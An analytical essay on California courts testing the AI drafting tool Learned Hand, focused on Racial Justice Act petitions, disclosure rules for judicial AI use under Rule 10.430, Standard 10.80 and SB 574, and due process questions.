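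The California Court of Appeal's *In re Tommie Lawson Lynex* (2026) describes a petition from a Los Angeles prisoner serving 50 years to life for a 1999 murder. Lynex filed it without a lawyer in January 2025 and asked for one. He attached a chart from the district attorney's office showing that prosecutors had charged far more Black than white defendants with murder and a firearm allegation between 1998 and 2000. Six weeks later, the judge denied everything because Lynex had not made the threshold showing.

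That was the wrong test, since a petitioner needs only a plausible allegation to get a lawyer. Lynex took the case to the Court of Appeal, still without a lawyer. In August the appellate judges told the trial court to appoint one or explain why not, and the trial judge "respectfully" declined. The Court of Appeal set the denial aside in January 2026, almost a year after the original ruling. Lynex won only a new review of his request, and the appellate judges did not decide whether his chart was enough.

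Another prisoner, David Pride, had more to support his claim. Law.co's *In re Pride* (2026), an online copy of an August 2026 appellate decision, describes a woman's sworn statement that she heard two lawyers talking in a courthouse elevator during his 1992 trial and later recognised them as Pride's prosecutor and public defender. The prosecutor allegedly warned that if Pride went free, there would be "more murders on our hands between the Blacks and the Hispanics". A San Bernardino judge found that this had nothing to do with racial bias. Pride had asked for a lawyer four days before the ruling, but the judge never addressed the request. The Court of Appeal ordered the trial court to appoint one.

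Neither opinion mentions AI, so both are best read as examples of ordinary judicial error. A good tool might have prevented part of the second error by listing the unanswered request for a lawyer. But citation checking would not have caught another mistake in the same ruling: the San Bernardino judge quoted the correct standard for releasing records, from a real case, and then applied a stricter one.

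These were probably not isolated errors. The California Legislature found that courts had denied lawyers to people making these claims "far more than they have appointed counsel". Horvitz & Levy reported that in early 2026 the state Supreme Court ordered a closer look at three Los Angeles petitions from prisoners without lawyers who had cited racial disparities in Three Strikes sentences. A tool that used past trial court rulings as models could copy their many mistaken denials.

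Most of the drafting is also for denials. If a judge finds that a petitioner has not made the threshold showing, section 1473 requires the judge to give the factual and legal reasons on the record or in a written order. It has no similar requirement for appointing a lawyer. A drafting tool would therefore probably save the most time when the judge denies a prisoner's petition.

No statewide count of Racial Justice Act petitions filed or awaiting decision appears to be public. The Commission on State Mandates cited a legislative estimate that people could file 100,000 claims, and another that about 90,000 prisoners might have viable ones. The Daily Journal reported in *Justices clarify and narrow path for Racial Justice Act claims* that courts have had to re-examine "thousands" of past convictions, but gave no breakdown.

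Los Angeles County supplied about 30 per cent of the state's prisoners in 2021. If it also received 30 per cent of 100,000 petitions, it would have 30,000, or about fifty for each of its judicial officers. Spread over several years, these would be a small addition to the caseload of a court that takes in 1.2 million cases annually, though a murder transcript takes much longer to read than a traffic ticket. The county public defender's costs suggest that few of these cases had reached a lawyer by 2024. The office reported spending $155,667 on older prison cases under the Act in the first half of that year and expected to spend $657,000 over the next twelve months, enough for only a few lawyers.

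### One petition, two drafts

Suppose a Los Angeles jury convicted Darnell Price, an invented petitioner who is Black, of armed robbery and attempted murder in 2006. In 2026 he sends the court an eleven-page handwritten petition from prison. He writes that the prosecutor called him a "predator" in her closing argument, and he attaches two pages of the transcript. The first contains that word. On the second, the prosecutor told jurors that "this is his jungle, and at night he hunts", a remark Price does not mention. He also attaches a chart of firearm charges by race and asks for a lawyer.

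In the first version, a research attorney reads the petition and begins a memo, using one of her 2024 denials as a template. She writes that Price has not shown a substantial likelihood of a violation. The judge's review is the first chance to catch the error. The judge remembers that the rules changed in January and sends the memo back. The attorney rereads the attachments with the lower standard in mind and notices the line about the jungle. Her new memo recommends appointing a lawyer, and the judge appoints one.

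The lawyer obtains the full closing argument, amends the petition to include both remarks, and asks the state for records on similar robberies because the chart alone proves little. The district attorney's office files a response. The judge finds that Price has now made the threshold showing and holds a hearing. At the hearing, a prosecution witness testifies that local people called the apartment complex where the robbery took place "the Jungle". If the judge believes the prosecutor meant only that, Price may lose. If the judge finds a violation, the state can still try to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the violation did not contribute to the verdict. Either way, lawyers for both sides will have read the whole argument and had a chance to correct the judge.

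In the second version, court staff upload the same petition to an AI drafting tool, which produces a three-page order denying it. The draft cites the appellate decision on "monster" and "predator", states that the chart does not compare similar defendants, and concludes that a violation is not substantially likely. It denies the request for a lawyer on the same ground, which is the wrong standard for that request. The cases it cites exist and its quotations are accurate, but it leaves out the line about the jungle.

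The research attorney could catch the omission by reading the attachments instead of only following the draft's links. The judge could catch the legal error by asking which test applies to a request for a lawyer. If both miss the problems, the judge signs the order. The district attorney's office may never have seen the petition. The next person able to spot the mistake is Price, who would receive a polished order in the prison mail and have to work out for himself that it addresses the wrong question. He would then have to write to the Court of Appeal, as Lynex did.

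An overworked attorney might instead miss the second transcript page, and well-designed software with the current rules might find it and recommend appointing a lawyer. Whoever writes the draft, a wrong recommendation to deny is more dangerous than a wrong recommendation to appoint a lawyer, because the court may never learn that it denied a sound petition. If it appoints a lawyer for a hopeless petition, it spends some public money, and the claim fails later, after both sides have examined it.

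A court could therefore limit the tool to flagging petitions that warrant a lawyer and bar it from drafting denials at the first screening. CalMatters reports no such limit in the Los Angeles contract.

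## Who objected, who defended the tests, and what has happened since?

The Los Angeles district attorney and a deputy public defender from the county, whose offices normally argue against each other, objected to using Learned Hand for criminal work. So did two judges of the court that had signed the contract, who spoke to CalMatters anonymously. In March, KFI AM 640 had reported similar concerns from an unnamed Los Angeles judge who was not part of the test and may have been one of those two. Two or three judges out of nearly 600 are poor evidence of what the bench thinks. None of these critics called for an end to the civil test in their published remarks.

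### Errors in both directions

Nathan Hochman, the district attorney, told CalMatters that the two criminal motions in the contract were his "greatest concern". With someone's liberty at stake, he did not want to risk an AI error that could send someone to prison who shouldn't be there, or mean that "somehow someone gets off".

Luis Ortega's motion to suppress the gun shows both risks. If a draft relied too heavily on the officer's report and the judge wrongly denied the motion, a jury would hear about a gun the police found illegally. If a draft wrongly recommended granting the motion and the judge agreed, prosecutors could not use the gun as evidence and would probably lose the case. A district attorney has an interest in avoiding the second error, but Hochman mentioned the wrongly imprisoned person first.

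David Slayton, the Los Angeles court's executive officer, responded that the court would not extend the tool to other areas until it had evaluated it and found it effective there. The court could evaluate the tool on old suppression motions without putting anyone's liberty at risk. That would address much of Hochman's concern about testing, but not his concern about later use. Slayton did not say whether the court would test criminal work this way.

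Klapper called for extra guardrails in criminal work, a bigger concession to this objection than one might expect from a seller. CalMatters does not report what those guardrails would be.

Hochman also said he did not know all the inputs behind an AI's answer. Klapper had addressed a similar worry in March. According to KFI AM 640, he said judges could check the output themselves and "see from particular sources where things are coming from". That is a reasonable answer for anything the draft cites. A link to the police report would let Ortega's judge confirm that the officer claimed to see the grip from the window, but it would not explain why the draft gave that claim more weight than the tinted glass. A judge can ask a research attorney that question, and can also ask the software, though its answer calls for some caution.

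Hochman considers the use of AI inevitable and would give it low-level, repetitive tasks, but he is "very hesitant to trust" it to analyze a case and reach a conclusion. In Ortega's case, he would presumably accept software checking that the prosecutor's citations exist, but not recommending a ruling. A summary is harder to classify because choosing which details to keep involves some analysis, and software that left out the tinted glass would have done that analysis badly.

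### Racial Justice Act petitions

One of the unnamed judges heard colleagues at the March luncheon suggest using the tool on Racial Justice Act petitions, and called the idea "outrageous". The judge expected inaccuracy to be a significant problem and also objected that the practice "dehumanizes the whole process". The judge said it would fail to treat petitioners as individuals with lived experiences and would bring back one-size-fits-all justice. The judge also predicted that the public would lose confidence in the courts' fairness.

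That objection would stand even if the tool matched a careful judge's decision on every one of 500 old petitions. Darnell Price, the invented prisoner whose prosecutor called him a "predator", would still have asked a court to consider whether racism tainted his conviction, and software would still have assessed his claim first. He would have received very little of a person's attention if the judge then read only the draft, instead of all eleven handwritten pages and the attachments.

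Court officials reply that the judge still decides. Rob Oftring Jr., the court's spokesman, said in March that help with research and drafting "does not supplant" the judge's independent role, and Presiding Judge Sergio Tapia said in Learned Hand's announcement that "judges make the final decisions". Both statements would still be true if a judge skimmed a draft denial and signed it, so they don't address the unnamed judge's worry about the thinking that comes before the signature.

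On the other hand, a human reader does not guarantee individual attention, as Tommie Lynex and David Pride found. The argument about delay from McCormack, the former Michigan chief justice, is strongest for orders appointing a lawyer, because a prisoner might prefer an AI-assisted order next month to an entirely human one in two years. It is a much weaker justification for AI-drafted denials.

The second unnamed judge refused to use the tool even to summarize these petitions. This goes further than objecting to tentative decisions, because a court could present a summary as the kind of routine help that Hochman accepts.

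Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender who specialises in Racial Justice Act cases, said it would be "highly problematic and bordering on unethical" for a judge to review the petitions with the tool. She said the petitions were unlike anything else the legal system had done, and that words with racial undertones were far beyond what AI could handle.

This claim about what language models can do is probably too strong, since a current model can explain why a prosecutor's talk of a jungle might demean a Black defendant. Lashley-Haynes makes a stronger point about how new the law is, because courts have few settled examples to compare with Price's case. Local usage can matter too. Neither software nor a research attorney could have learned from the two pages he attached that "the Jungle" was a nickname for an apartment complex.

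She and Hochman both oppose using the tool for post-conviction work, but for different reasons. He distrusts AI analysis "at this point" in any case where liberty is at stake, and fears wrongful releases as well as wrongful imprisonment. Good test results and a clearer account of the inputs might change his mind. She objected to its use on one kind of petition, because of a limit she regards as inherent in the technology. Their offices would usually be on opposite sides of such a petition, which may accuse a prosecutor of racial bias.

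Klapper called building a Racial Justice Act module "a very fraught decision". The joint development he proposes could bring in judges who know the Act. The bias testing, which he considers easier on a machine than on a person, could answer some of Lashley-Haynes's doubts about language. Neither would satisfy the judge who thinks a person should assess these claims from the start. Klapper did not mention a role for public defenders or prosecutors, who would be well placed to find errors that hurt their own side.

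Even the tool's defenders accept some limit. Klapper has said that no technology company, including his own, should make "consequential decisions for the public". McCormack told the Wall Street Journal that courts should always keep "humans in the loop", according to *SB 574* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill on AI in legal work. They and the unnamed judge therefore agree that a person must decide, but disagree about whether software may propose the decision first.

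### A plan or an option

The court's defenders can fairly say that critics are objecting to something that has not happened. Slayton said the court was being "very deliberate and careful". Judge Samantha Jessner, who chairs the technology committee, told CalMatters that judges have "a duty and obligation to explore" whether AI has a place in their work, and that the test lets them do so. Without testing such products, a court would have little evidence of its own for rejecting one.

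Jason Galkin said Riverside had no criteria for expansion because the court hadn't decided whether to expand. That is fair enough for a small trial. But the court had already suggested criminal tasks to Klapper, and criteria are more credible when a court writes them before it sees the results and before its staff come to depend on the software.

The objectors have a practical reason to speak before there is a plan. Los Angeles announced its civil test about a month after starting it. If it did the same with suppression motions, Hochman could learn about the change after judges had begun reading the drafts. The court has already signed terms that cover those motions, so it may not need a new contract that outsiders could notice.

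The company also describes the Los Angeles arrangement more confidently than the court does. Klapper's undated biography on Stanford Law School's site lists the Los Angeles court as one where the product is "currently deployed". In May, the court's spokesperson said implementation was months or years away. Speaker biographies are promotional, and "deployed" may mean only that six judges and their attorneys can log in.

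### Who would approve criminal use

Slayton said any move beyond civil cases would depend on whether "the court leadership" was comfortable with it, but did not say who that includes. It could mean the presiding judge, the heads of the criminal branch, the executive officer or some combination of them, and they may disagree.

This vagueness matters more because, by Jessner's account, judges could not take part in the contract negotiations. Courts have sensible reasons to keep judges out of negotiations with vendors, since a vendor might later appear before them in a lawsuit. But if the chair of the technology committee did not know that the contract covered more than civil cases, the committee had presumably not debated whether it should. The administrators seem to have settled which decisions the software might assist with before many of the judges who make those decisions knew about it.

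A judge can still decline to use the tool, as the second unnamed judge would. But prisoners cannot count on getting a judge who has refused, and even in that judge's courtroom they are protected only if the research attorney also declines.

Others have proposed ways to give more people a say in how courts use AI. Zavala (2026), in *Artificial Justice?*, a piece for the League of Women Voters' Pasadena-area newsletter, suggested that voters ask candidates for Los Angeles judgeships how they view AI in judicial decisions and what safeguards they would support. These are good questions, but a newly elected judge would be one of hundreds and, by Jessner's account, would have no part in negotiating the contract. Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, written with Daniel Ho, called for a secure testing environment that the judiciary controls. This would give judges more control over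 the experiments, but a court would still have to name the person or committee with the authority to move a tool from experiments to prisoners' petitions.

CalMatters reports no formal role for the district attorney or the public defender in approving expansion at either court. Giving both offices notice before any criminal test, and a chance to comment on the criteria, would be a small burden, and court leaders could still go ahead over their objections.

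### Since May 2026

As of early December 2026, neither court appears to have published an evaluation, announced a change to its agreement or said anything further about criminal use. No other California court appears to have announced a test of the tool. If Los Angeles kept to the quarterly schedule Slayton described, it should have finished about three evaluations by now. Its test is due to end in early 2027, so the court must soon decide whether to continue.

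Events in Nevada County lend some support to Hochman's fear. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that an appeals court had appointed a judge to consider sanctions against the county's district attorney. Over two months in 2025, prosecutors there had used generative AI to write or proofread documents and filed falsehoods in four criminal cases, including one involving a habeas petition to free a man from jail. The California Supreme Court had asked the appeals court in January to consider a deeper investigation.

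Madison Maxwell, a former prosecutor who oversaw three of the cases, said in a sworn declaration that a supervisor had urged staff to use AI without giving them a policy or training. She also said the supervisor had stopped her from immediately reporting the mistakes. Maxwell was arguing against sanctions on herself, so she had a reason to blame the office. The office did not immediately respond to Johnson.

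The Nevada County errors were made by lawyers for one side, not by judges, and did not come from Learned Hand. But they show that a professional duty to check AI text does not always prevent errors in criminal cases, and Los Angeles relies on a similar duty when it tells judges to review every draft. Defenders of the tests could argue that citation-checking software might have caught some of the falsehoods before a judge relied on them. Checking citations is the kind of routine work that Hochman would allow.

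State legislators came close to requiring judges to disclose AI help. SB 574, Senator Tom Umberg's bill on AI in legal work, had passed the state Senate 39–0. On 22 June, four weeks after CalMatters published, the bill was amended in a way that would have required judicial officers to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. Daily Journal's *AI ethics bill for courts moves ahead in Assembly committee* (2026) reported that this would cover civil and criminal cases. On its face, the wording would have covered Riverside's research memos as well as Los Angeles's tentative rulings. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the CalMatters article in its analysis but did not say the article had prompted the amendment.

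The disclosure duty stayed in the bill for about a week. On 30 June the Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill 7–0. The committee's chair, Ash Kalra, wrote the Racial Justice Act. At the hearing Umberg said he wanted to be "transparent as to how AI is implemented in the courts". But according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Judiciary Committee's amendments removed the disclosure duty. Instead, every two years the Judicial Council would have to revisit Standard 10.80, its guideline for judges who use generative AI in deciding cases.

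The analysis gives no reason for the change and lists no court or judges' group among the bill's supporters or opponents. The only registered opponent was the American Arbitration Association, which McCormack now runs. The association offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes, and its published objections concerned arbitration.

The legislature sent the bill to the governor in late August. California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026), a news item from the state judiciary, described new duties for lawyers and mentioned none for judges. On 30 September, Governor Newsom signed a group of AI laws that included limits on AI use in legal practice, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*. SB 574 was almost certainly among them, since Carolino's *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (2026) cited a law firm's observation that California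 was one of the first states to explicitly regulate lawyers' use of the technology.

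## Must people be told when AI works on their case?

People usually do not have to be told. California requires a label only when AI produced an entire document that a court gives to the public, and it is unclear whether this requirement covers rulings. A judge who uses AI to decide a case may choose whether to mention it.

### The rule and the standard

The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains Rule 10.430 and Standard 10.80, which both took effect on 1 September 2025.

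Rule 10.430 required courts to adopt AI policies by December 2025. Each policy must cover all use of AI by court staff. It must also cover judges, but only for tasks outside their adjudicative role, which is deciding cases. A presiding judge's notice about courthouse closures would be outside that role.

The policy must require disclosure if the final version of a work provided to the public "consists entirely" of AI output. The court must then attach a clear label or statement that names the AI system and describes how the court used it.

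Standard 10.80 covers judges when they decide cases. It is a guideline, with "should" where the rule has "must". A judge who uses AI to create content for the public "should consider whether to disclose" it, so a judge who considers disclosure and decides against it has followed the guideline.

Both texts are stricter about checking AI material than about disclosing it. Staff must, and judges should, take reasonable steps to verify what the AI produced and correct any errors. If they do this well, it protects litigants more than a label would. But someone who doesn't know AI was involved has no particular reason to ask whether anyone checked its work.

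Research attorneys count as court staff because the rule's definition includes all court employees. Whether an AI draft must be disclosed can therefore depend on who asked the software for it. The table shows how the two texts apply to five documents, assuming the court's policy contains only the disclosure clause that the rule requires.

| Document | If court staff used the AI | If the judge used the AI |
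| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal research memo | No duty, because the public never receives it | No duty, for the same reason |
| AI summary that the judge reads | No duty | No duty |
| Tentative ruling that the judge edited | No label required; unclear whether the judge should consider disclosure | The judge should consider disclosure |
| Order that the judge adopted unchanged | Unclear; the policy may require a label | The judge should consider disclosure |
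| Public notice written wholly by AI | Label required | Label required, because the notice decides no case |

Nobody has to disclose the AI summary, although it could matter more than anything else in the table. If a summary of Darnell Price's petition left out the page about the jungle and the judge relied on that summary, Price could end up without a lawyer. The judge's order might still contain no AI text.

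### Where the answer is unclear

Suppose instead that a research attorney uploads Price's petition and the judge signs the software's three-page denial unchanged. On one reading, the order needs a label because the attorney is court staff, the policy covers staff use of AI for any purpose, and the order consists entirely of AI output. But denying a petition is clearly part of deciding a case, so the judge could reasonably think that only Standard 10.80 applies.

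The AI Task Force that Hill chaired, which drafted both texts, acknowledged this problem in its June 2025 report, saying that courts might struggle to decide whether to disclose AI use in a ruling partly written by a staff attorney. It hoped a narrow disclosure rule would make such conflicts rare. The report is in a packet of committee papers that opens with the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025).

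Rebecca Delfino, a professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, had pointed out that a judge might adopt an attorney's draft without knowing that AI helped write it. The judge then couldn't consider disclosing the AI use. Standard 10.80 expressly includes material that others prepared for the judge in its items on accuracy and bias, but not in its item on disclosure.

The word "entirely" is also unclear, because neither text defines it. The task force explained that it meant content that no person had created or edited. This suggests that even a small change, such as an attorney correcting one date in an AI draft or a judge adding a sentence, could remove the duty.

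This has an odd result in Los Angeles, where officials say judges must edit every AI draft of a tentative ruling. Editing is a sensible protection against mistakes, but it also removes any duty to label the ruling.

The task force also did not define "adjudicative role". A subcommittee of presiding judges and court executives had asked for a definition, warning that some judges might regard most of their tasks as adjudicative. For example, a standing order on how lawyers should submit exhibits doesn't decide any dispute, but it affects how the judge will hear many of them. The task force left each judge to decide whether such a task is adjudicative. A judge who decides that the order is adjudicative only has to consider disclosing the use of AI, even if AI wrote the whole order.

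### How "a substantial portion" became "entirely"

The task force began with a lower threshold. The model policy it published in February 2025, which courts could adopt or adapt, required a disclaimer or watermark whenever AI output made up "a substantial portion" of a written or visual work for the public. The task force's first draft of Rule 10.430 used the same threshold. It went out for comment in March as part of the Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Administration* (2025).

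If a clerk had AI write a five-page guide to small claims and then rewrote one page, the March draft would almost certainly have required a label, but the final rule doesn't require one.

Twelve of the nineteen comments received by the mid-April deadline dealt with disclosure. Many commenters complained that nobody could tell what "substantial" meant. Judge Curtis Karnow of San Francisco said people generally take AI output as a first draft, check the sources and perhaps edit every sentence lightly. He asked whether the result still contained a substantial portion of AI text. He also wondered whether "substantial" might refer to the most important part of a document, even if it was only a few lines long.

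Delfino's proposed definition would have covered AI text that materially influenced a work's reasoning, outcome or language, or made up more than 20 per cent of the work. She also wanted disclosure when AI materially informed a decision but none of its text appeared in the decision. That requirement would have covered the summary of Price's petition.

Other commenters wanted disclosure of any AI use in court documents. SEIU California, a labor union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, objected that staff had binding requirements while judges deciding cases had only a guideline. Delfino made the same criticism, asking why, if disclosure exists to maintain public trust, the duty should be stronger for an informational notice than for the resolution of a legal dispute.

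The task force answered that judicial ethics rules, not a rule of administration, should settle how judges use AI to decide cases. That explains why it wanted to leave the subject to another body, but not why a ruling should need less transparency than a notice in the meantime.

Courts mostly asked for a weaker duty. Among them, the Los Angeles County Superior Court, which began testing Learned Hand about ten months later, argued that mandatory disclosure was redundant if staff had already checked the material for accuracy and bias, and that it could impose an "undue administrative burden". The court proposed giving staff the same discretion as judges. Its examples were a message for a bar publication and a routine email, which few people would want labeled, but the proposal would have applied equally to a research attorney's draft of a ruling.

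The subcommittee of presiding judges and court executives also preferred discretion. San Francisco's court reported that its judicial leadership was "a bit concerned" about judges notifying parties of AI use for any purpose.

The task force made the change to "entirely" in its report of 16 June 2025. It considered defining "substantial portion" but thought it was too early to do so, because courts were only beginning to find uses for the technology. It wanted people to know when they were dealing with AI and not a person, as with a chatbot on a court website. It saw less value in disclosure when staff used AI for research or to edit their own writing, and it worried that a broad duty to disclose would cause unjustified mistrust and discourage the use of helpful tools.

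The final rule does not give courts the full discretion some of them wanted. It is stricter than the March draft in one respect, because it specifies what a label must contain. Previously, only the model policy did that.

The wording on disclosure in Standard 10.80 was the same in March as in July, so California did not drop a plan to make judges disclose AI use in their decisions. The narrower threshold mattered mainly for staff, including research attorneys. If a posted tentative ruling had kept most of an attorney's AI draft, the March wording would have given the parties a decent argument that the ruling needed a label. The final wording gives them almost no argument once the judge has edited the draft.

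Six commenters wanted to ban AI altogether for adjudicative tasks such as writing opinions and orders. Justice Lamar Baker of the Court of Appeal came close to that position, with a possible exception for the AI in established legal research services. He thought the standard would let a judge upload the briefs, have AI write the opinion, read it and file it without telling the parties. The task force replied that ethics rules probably forbid judges from having AI write their opinions, but it declined to ban or approve the practice.

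Baker also said that if courts had to use AI to resolve disputes, he wanted a small pilot program with "much greater public transparency" about what the participating courts were doing. Los Angeles has since kept its test small, with six judges, but has not been as open as Baker wanted.

The task force promised to reconsider the disclosure requirement once it knew more about how courts use AI. The reviews of Standard 10.80 every two years under SB 574 would be an obvious time to do so.

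### The policies in Los Angeles and Riverside

Rule 10.430 sets a minimum, and a court may adopt a stricter policy. The Judicial Council of California's June report gives broader disclosure as an example. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts could therefore have required their judges and attorneys to tell people when they used Learned Hand, without waiting for the state.

According to CalMatters, the Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only for documents written entirely with AI. This is probably right, because it closely matches the wording of the rule and fits the position Los Angeles took in its 2025 comment.

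CalMatters lists "a motion, decision, or other document" among the things that would need a label. This may be a loose paraphrase, since parties, not courts, write motions. More importantly, Rule 10.430 doesn't require a court's policy to cover a judge's own use of AI in a decision.

Santa Barbara County Superior Court's (2025) policy follows the state rule exactly, covering staff who use AI for any purpose but judges only when they use it outside their adjudicative role. If the Los Angeles and Riverside policies have the same scope, a judge there could generate a decision entirely with AI and the court's policy would not require a label. If their policies do cover such decisions, as CalMatters' wording implies, the two courts went further than the state requires, but only for rulings that no person edited.

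Law360's *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* reports that most superior courts allow the technology, so these local choices matter throughout California. The California Employment Lawyers Association had asked for one statewide standard because it feared that people's treatment would vary by county. The task force preferred to let each court adapt its policy to its tools and staff. A lawyer with cases in three counties may therefore need to read three policies to learn what each court promises to disclose.

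### A stricter rule for people who file papers

Some litigants have a clearer duty to disclose AI use than the judges who rule on their cases. A local rule of the Santa Clara County Superior Court says anyone who files ex parte material must disclose any text, recordings or images in it that AI produced. Ex parte material asks a judge to act without the usual notice to the other side. The rule also covers documents that AI wrote only in part, so a single AI-written paragraph appears to be enough to require disclosure.

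It makes sense to be stricter about these filings because the other side may have little or no chance to correct a mistake before the judge acts, so the judge needs to know where to be careful. A prisoner without a lawyer is in much the same position when a judge screens their Racial Justice Act petition. Yet if AI drafts the denial, Standard 10.80 only requires the judge to consider disclosing that.

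The disclosure duty that briefly stood in SB 574 would have closed this gap, even for rulings that a person had edited.

### What would disclosure achieve?

The Orange County Bar Association told the task force that a short explanation of how a judge used AI would let the parties challenge that use. How much the explanation helps depends on whether the parties have another chance to be heard.

Ana Ruiz, who slipped in the supermarket, would gain fairly little from being told that AI worked on her case. Her lawyer reads the tentative ruling the evening before the hearing and can see that it ignores the dried juice. The lawyer can point this out whether a person or a program overlooked it. A disclosure might prompt a closer look at the evidence, but a competent lawyer would check it closely without one.

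Price would gain more. If he knew that software had drafted his denial, he would have a reason to compare it with every page he sent, including the page it leaves out. He could also tell the Court of Appeal that AI had produced the first analysis of his petition. That wouldn't prove an error, but the appellate judges might be more suspicious of the denial when they read the attachments.

Labels could also help people find errors repeated across cases. Suppose a public defender sees nine orders from different judges that all apply the wrong test to a prisoner's request for a lawyer. California judges made that mistake before they had Learned Hand, so the nine orders might look like ordinary human error. If all nine had a label naming the same software, the defender would suspect the tool, and the court could search for other orders with the same error. This is probably the best argument for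 disclosure, because it addresses Kralik's concern about many courtrooms sharing one tool.

Both sides of the debate appeal to public trust. Delfino argued that trust would suffer if people learned that AI had an unseen influence on judges' decisions. David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor whose center works with the Los Angeles court on other AI projects, raised the possibility that readers might distrust labelled self-help guides and similar information even after staff had carefully checked them.

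Engstrom's concern is stronger for a self-help guide than for a ruling. Someone who ignores an accurate guide to eviction law because of its AI label may miss a deadline, while someone who distrusts a ruling still has to obey it and will probably read it more closely or appeal. Unjustified mistrust does harm, and not disclosing the tool prevents it only until a reporter obtains the contract. A court can reduce that mistrust by publishing evidence that the tool works.

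### Memos, ordinary software and extra appeals

Opponents of disclosure fairly point out that courts don't tell the parties which research attorney worked on a motion or show them the memo. Delfino accepted that this confidentiality is a long-standing norm. It lets attorneys be frank and judges change their minds. But a notice that AI helped with a memo would not reveal what the memo recommended. People also know that judges have staff, but they can't guess which courtrooms use Learned Hand.

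The spread of AI through ordinary software is a harder problem. The task force noted that a broad disclosure rule could cover legal research services and grammar checkers. Karnow expected AI to become so embedded in other programs that users wouldn't know it was there. San Francisco's court added that staff reuse text and revise it through many drafts, so a court would have to track AI use from the start to disclose it reliably. If every order ended up with a label, readers would learn nothing from the labels.

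This argument is strong against requiring judges to disclose every use of AI, but weak against requiring them to disclose the use of Learned Hand. A judge may not notice an AI feature in a word processor, but would almost certainly notice a program that takes in the parties' briefs and returns a proposed ruling. A court could limit the duty to software that summarizes a party's case, analyses the merits or drafts a decision. Some uses would still be borderline, such as a research service that answers a legal question in three paragraphs. But the rule would cover the uses most likely to affect a ruling, without requiring judges to disclose grammar checks.

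Labels might also invite needless challenges. A party who loses has a reason to blame the software, and courts that bought it to save time could spend the time saved handling complaints about it. The state could reduce this risk by specifying that a ruling cannot be reversed solely because AI was used, so a challenger would still have to identify an actual mistake. Some people would still complain, but at least some of their complaints should help courts learn how often the tool fails.

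The Los Angeles test is small enough that the court could post a single notice instead of labeling individual documents. The notice would name the six judges, the types of motion and the software, and say whether any of the motions are still awaiting a decision. It would fit on one page and reveal nothing about any judge's deliberations. It would be much less useful to Price, who can't easily check a court's website from prison, so a court that extended the tool to petitions like his would need to put the notice in the order.

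## Could undisclosed AI drafting violate due process?

Undisclosed AI drafting could violate due process, but the lack of disclosure alone probably wouldn't. A defendant would have a much better claim if the judge signed an AI draft without considering the case, or relied on a fact the software had introduced from outside the case. No published decision appears to have settled the question. The closest authorities are older cases about human assistants, a confidential report and a secret risk score.

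Due process is the constitutional guarantee that the government will use fair procedures before it takes away a person's life, liberty or property. It generally requires notice, a fair chance to be heard, and a decision by a neutral judge. How much procedure a person gets depends on what is at stake. Courts usually require less after a conviction than before one, and the Los Angeles contract covers post-conviction relief.

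Suppose Darnell Price learns that software drafted the order denying his Racial Justice Act petition. He could complain that the judge did not really decide the petition, that the decision rested on material he had no chance to answer, or that he cannot examine how the software works. Each complaint depends on different facts and different cases, though people often treat them as one.

### The duty to decide personally

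In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture fixed the maximum rates agents could charge for buying and selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents sued, alleging that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or arguments, and knew the case only from talking to his staff.

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Hughes wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the order could not stand if this was true, because "the one who decides must hear." But he allowed an examiner to take the testimony and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it, as long as the Secretary then considered and appraised the evidence himself.

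A judge who reads Price's petition, the attachments and the AI draft before ruling has met this duty, but one who signs the draft without opening the petition has not. The case is harder if the judge reads only the draft and follows a few of its links. The Secretary could rely on his staff's analysis of an enormous record, but a judge has less excuse for not reading eleven handwritten pages.

Hughes based the duty on a statute that required a "full hearing" and said he did not need to decide the constitutional question. The case also concerned a government official, not a judge. But he described the Secretary's duty as "akin to that of a judge", so it would be odd if judges owed less.

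A later case, *KFC National Management Corp v. National Labor Relations Board*, raised due process directly. Members of the labor board let staff assistants cast votes for them on whether to review regional officials' decisions, and there was no evidence that the members normally checked those votes. The board said that members gave difficult cases their personal attention and that this one was routine. According to *Decision-Making Responsibility* (1974), a law review note on the case, a federal appeals court held that neither the labor statute nor administrative due process allowed members to hand over such decisions through a general authorisation.

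A court that let software deny "routine" prisoner petitions, with judges signing whatever it produced, would have much the same problem. Los Angeles officials describe a different process, in which a judge must review and edit every AI draft. Whether that is enough depends on how judges review the drafts in practice.

The rest of the stockyards litigation showed that the standard is not very demanding. When the case went back to the lower court, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record, which had about 10,000 pages of testimony, to get its drift. He had taken the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read. He said the order represented his "own independent reactions to the findings" of his staff. In 1938 the U.S. Supreme Court assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough, though it struck down his order for another reason. A judge who had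 read both sides' briefs and then formed an independent reaction to an AI draft would probably meet the standard.

### Material the defendant could not answer

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the Secretary's order in 1938 because the officials who had argued the government's side had also written the findings. They drafted 180 findings, discussed them privately with the Secretary, and gave them to him to sign. He changed a few of the rates. The agents first saw the findings when they received the final order. The Court called this "a vital defect" and compared it to a judge privately adopting findings written by the plaintiff's lawyer.

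An AI draft is not a close match, because Learned Hand is not a party to the case and has no evident stake in whether Price wins. The match would be closer if the district attorney's office had written a summary for the software to work from and nobody had shown it to Price.

The court also said that fairness applies to the concluding parts of a procedure as well as the taking of evidence. This helps explain why a tentative ruling is a useful safeguard. Ana Ruiz's lawyer sees one before the hearing, but Price sees nothing until the judge has denied his petition.

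The leading case on undisclosed information is *Gardner v. Florida* (1977). A jury had convicted Gardner of murdering his wife and recommended a life sentence, but the judge sentenced him to death, relying partly on a background report with a confidential section that neither side's lawyers had seen. Justice Stevens concluded that Florida had denied Gardner due process by sentencing him partly on "information which he had no opportunity to deny or explain".

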